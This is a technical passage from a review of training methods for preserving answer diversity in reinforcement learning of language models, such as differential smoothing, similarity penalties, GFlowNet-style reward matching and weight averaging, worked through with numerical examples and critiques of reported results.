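Gai and colleagues analyse a version in which the extra terms use the reference policy's log-probabilities and the objective includes a KL penalty with coefficient β. At the optimum, the probability of each correct answer is proportional to π_ref^(1 − γ_p/β). A 60:40 reference split between two correct answers becomes 55:45 if γ_p is half of β and 50:50 if they are equal. If γ_p is larger than β, the answer that was rarer under the reference policy becomes the more likely one.

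In training, the method uses the log-probabilities of the policy that produced the samples. Unlike UCPO, it still updates the policy when every answer in a group is correct. In that case, its expected update equals that of an entropy bonus with coefficient γ_p, so it also shrinks near collapse.

Another weakness is that longer correct answers tend to get a larger bonus, whatever their strategy, because log π(y) covers the complete answer. For 1,000 tokens at 0.25 nats each, log π(y) is about −250. With γ_p = 0.03, the value used for Countdown, a correct answer of that length gains 7.5, nearly three times the largest advantage that GRPO can assign in a group of eight.

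Gai and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 0.2 to 2.9 points in pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points in pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks. They also compared trained models with the base model at up to 8,192 attempts, and the table gives the change in percentage points.

| Attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

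Differential smoothing avoided the loss at very large numbers of attempts, but it was slightly behind GRPO at 16, 64 and 128 attempts, which contradicts the paper's claim of improvement at every *k*. The paper's theorem comparing the method with an entropy bonus also probably has a misprinted inequality sign. As printed, the inequality gives differential smoothing the higher value on a concentration measure where lower means more diverse, but the surrounding text describes differential smoothing as more diverse.

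### Penalising similar solutions

None of these updates except density scaling takes account of how similar two answers are. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty for similarity to the entropy bonus:

J(π) + βH(π) − μQ(π), where Q(π) = Σ_a Σ_b k(a, b)π(a)π(b)

The function k(a, b), called a kernel, is large when answers a and b are alike. Q is therefore the average similarity of two independent samples. In the recommended version, k is zero unless both answers are correct, so the penalty doesn't reward a model for giving varied wrong answers.

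In the earlier problem, strategy A has 30 wordings and strategy B has one. With an entropy bonus alone, the target split between A and B is 97:3. If the similarity k is 1 for two wordings of the same strategy and 0 for wordings of different strategies, adding a similarity penalty ten times as strong as the bonus changes the target to 58:42. A's remaining lead comes from the entropy bonus.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give the general condition that the penalty must not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Only correct answers incur the penalty, so a policy can also reduce it by making more errors. If a problem has just one strategy and μ is 1, the objective without the entropy term is Z − Z², which is highest at 50% accuracy. Full accuracy is optimal in this example only if μ is at most 0.5.

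They suggest basing the kernel on text embeddings or, in mathematics, on which proof steps depend on which. The result can be no better than the kernel's measure of similarity. If embeddings place two wordings of one proof far apart, the penalty preserves differences in wording. If they place two different proofs close together, the penalty pushes the policy away from using both.

### Matching a reward distribution

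Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample outputs in proportion to their rewards. One standard loss for a sampled output *a* is

(log C + log π(a) − log r_a)²

where C is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every output only when π(a) = r_a/C. The target is thus the same as under inverse probability scaling. If exp(r_a/β) replaces r_a, it becomes the target of an entropy bonus. FlowRL adapts this approach to reasoning in language models.

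Differential smoothing and the similarity penalty add a preference for variety to an objective that still maximises reward. Reward matching instead specifies the whole distribution, so a slightly worse output keeps its assigned share. But the ordinary loss doesn't account for similarity between outputs, so strategy A in the example again gets 97%.

Even with a good target, the policy can be slow to reach it. When the loss uses only the policy's own samples, each output a contributes to the expected gradient in proportion to its probability π(a), so rare outputs have little effect on the update. But the loss can also use outputs from other sources, because it is zero for every output when the policy matches the target.

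Tests of reward matching gave mixed results. FlowRL did no better than GRPO on Sinha and colleagues' grid and recovered fewer hypotheses on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. In Shekhawat and colleagues' navigation task, a GFlowNet covered all four destinations, with shares between 18.7% and 31.8%, and matched the fine shape of the target better than density scaling did. These results don't establish how reward matching compares with the other remedies, because the tasks and implementations differ and the two papers share authors who were testing their own alternatives.

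### Limiting what one reward can do

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, address a different feature of policy-gradient training. A policy can keep learning from the same reward indefinitely, so even a small difference in reward can eventually produce near certainty. Their action-conditioned update subtracts the reward that the model already expects from the chosen action. For a single choice, the advantage is

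r − q(a)

where q(a) is the current estimate of the reward for *a*. Once the estimate is accurate, the same reward no longer changes the policy.

In the simplest case, each sample of *a* changes only the logit of *a*. Suppose q(a), a running estimate of the reward, starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way to the reward r_a at each sample, and the logit rises by a tenth of r_a − q(a). With a reward of 1, the logit rises by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, for a total of 1. In general, the total rise is r_a, so the final policy is proportional to π_0(a) exp(r_a), where π_0 is the starting policy. Rewards of 11 and 10 turn an even split into 73:27, and two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio.

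This result depends on sampling every output often enough for its estimate to become accurate. If rewards are noisy, r − q(a) also keeps fluctuating around zero, so the logits continue to drift. Using a neural network adds errors to the estimates. Turner and Einhorn tested the update on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma. The model learned a mixed strategy instead of collapsing onto one action, but it remained unclear whether it was converging to the predicted distribution.

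### Averaging early and late weights

Dang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k. To recover diversity after training, they averaged the weights of a late checkpoint with those of an early one. The averaged model recovered nearly all the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1. Raising the sampling temperature didn't give the same combination of gains. Reinforcement learning also reached better results with less data when it started from the averaged model.

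With one logit per answer, averaging two checkpoints gives each answer the geometric mean of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the two correct answers and the wrong one start at 30%, 20% and 50%. The late policy splits 95:5 between the correct answers and is wrong 0.05% of the time. Averaging the starting and late checkpoints gives 82%, 16% and 2.4%. The effective number of correct modes rises from 1.23 to 1.56, but some errors return. This simple model can't explain the higher pass@1 that Dang and colleagues measured, which must come from how a network's weights interact.

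Averaging moves the late policy back towards the early one, including the early policy's imbalances, rather than towards a separate target distribution. The main evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well averaging would reverse a collapse caused by policy-gradient training.

### Unsampled modes and the choice of what to count

A correct answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one in 125,000 groups of eight. Until it appears, neither inverse scaling nor UCPO can increase its weight in the update. A similarity penalty can discourage common answers, but it doesn't provide the missing one. Weight averaging helps only if the early checkpoint still produced the answer. Otherwise, the answer has to come from outside the policy's own samples, for example from another model or a written solution.

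The methods also need a definition of what counts as an outcome. The table applies several of the methods to strategy A, which has 30 wordings with a probability of 1% each, and strategy B, which has one wording with a probability of 20%. Every correct wording earns the same reward.

| Method | Target split between A and B |
|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the starting policy | 60:40 |
| Inverse scaling or UCPO, each wording counted separately | 97:3 |
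| Inverse scaling, each strategy counted once | 50:50 |
| Differential smoothing with γ_p = β/2 | 87:13 |
| Similarity penalty ten times as strong as the entropy bonus | 58:42 |

Inverse scaling appears twice with the same formula and the same rewards, but strategy B's target share is 3% in one case and 50% in the other. The share depends on whether two wordings count as one outcome or two, which is decided before training starts.
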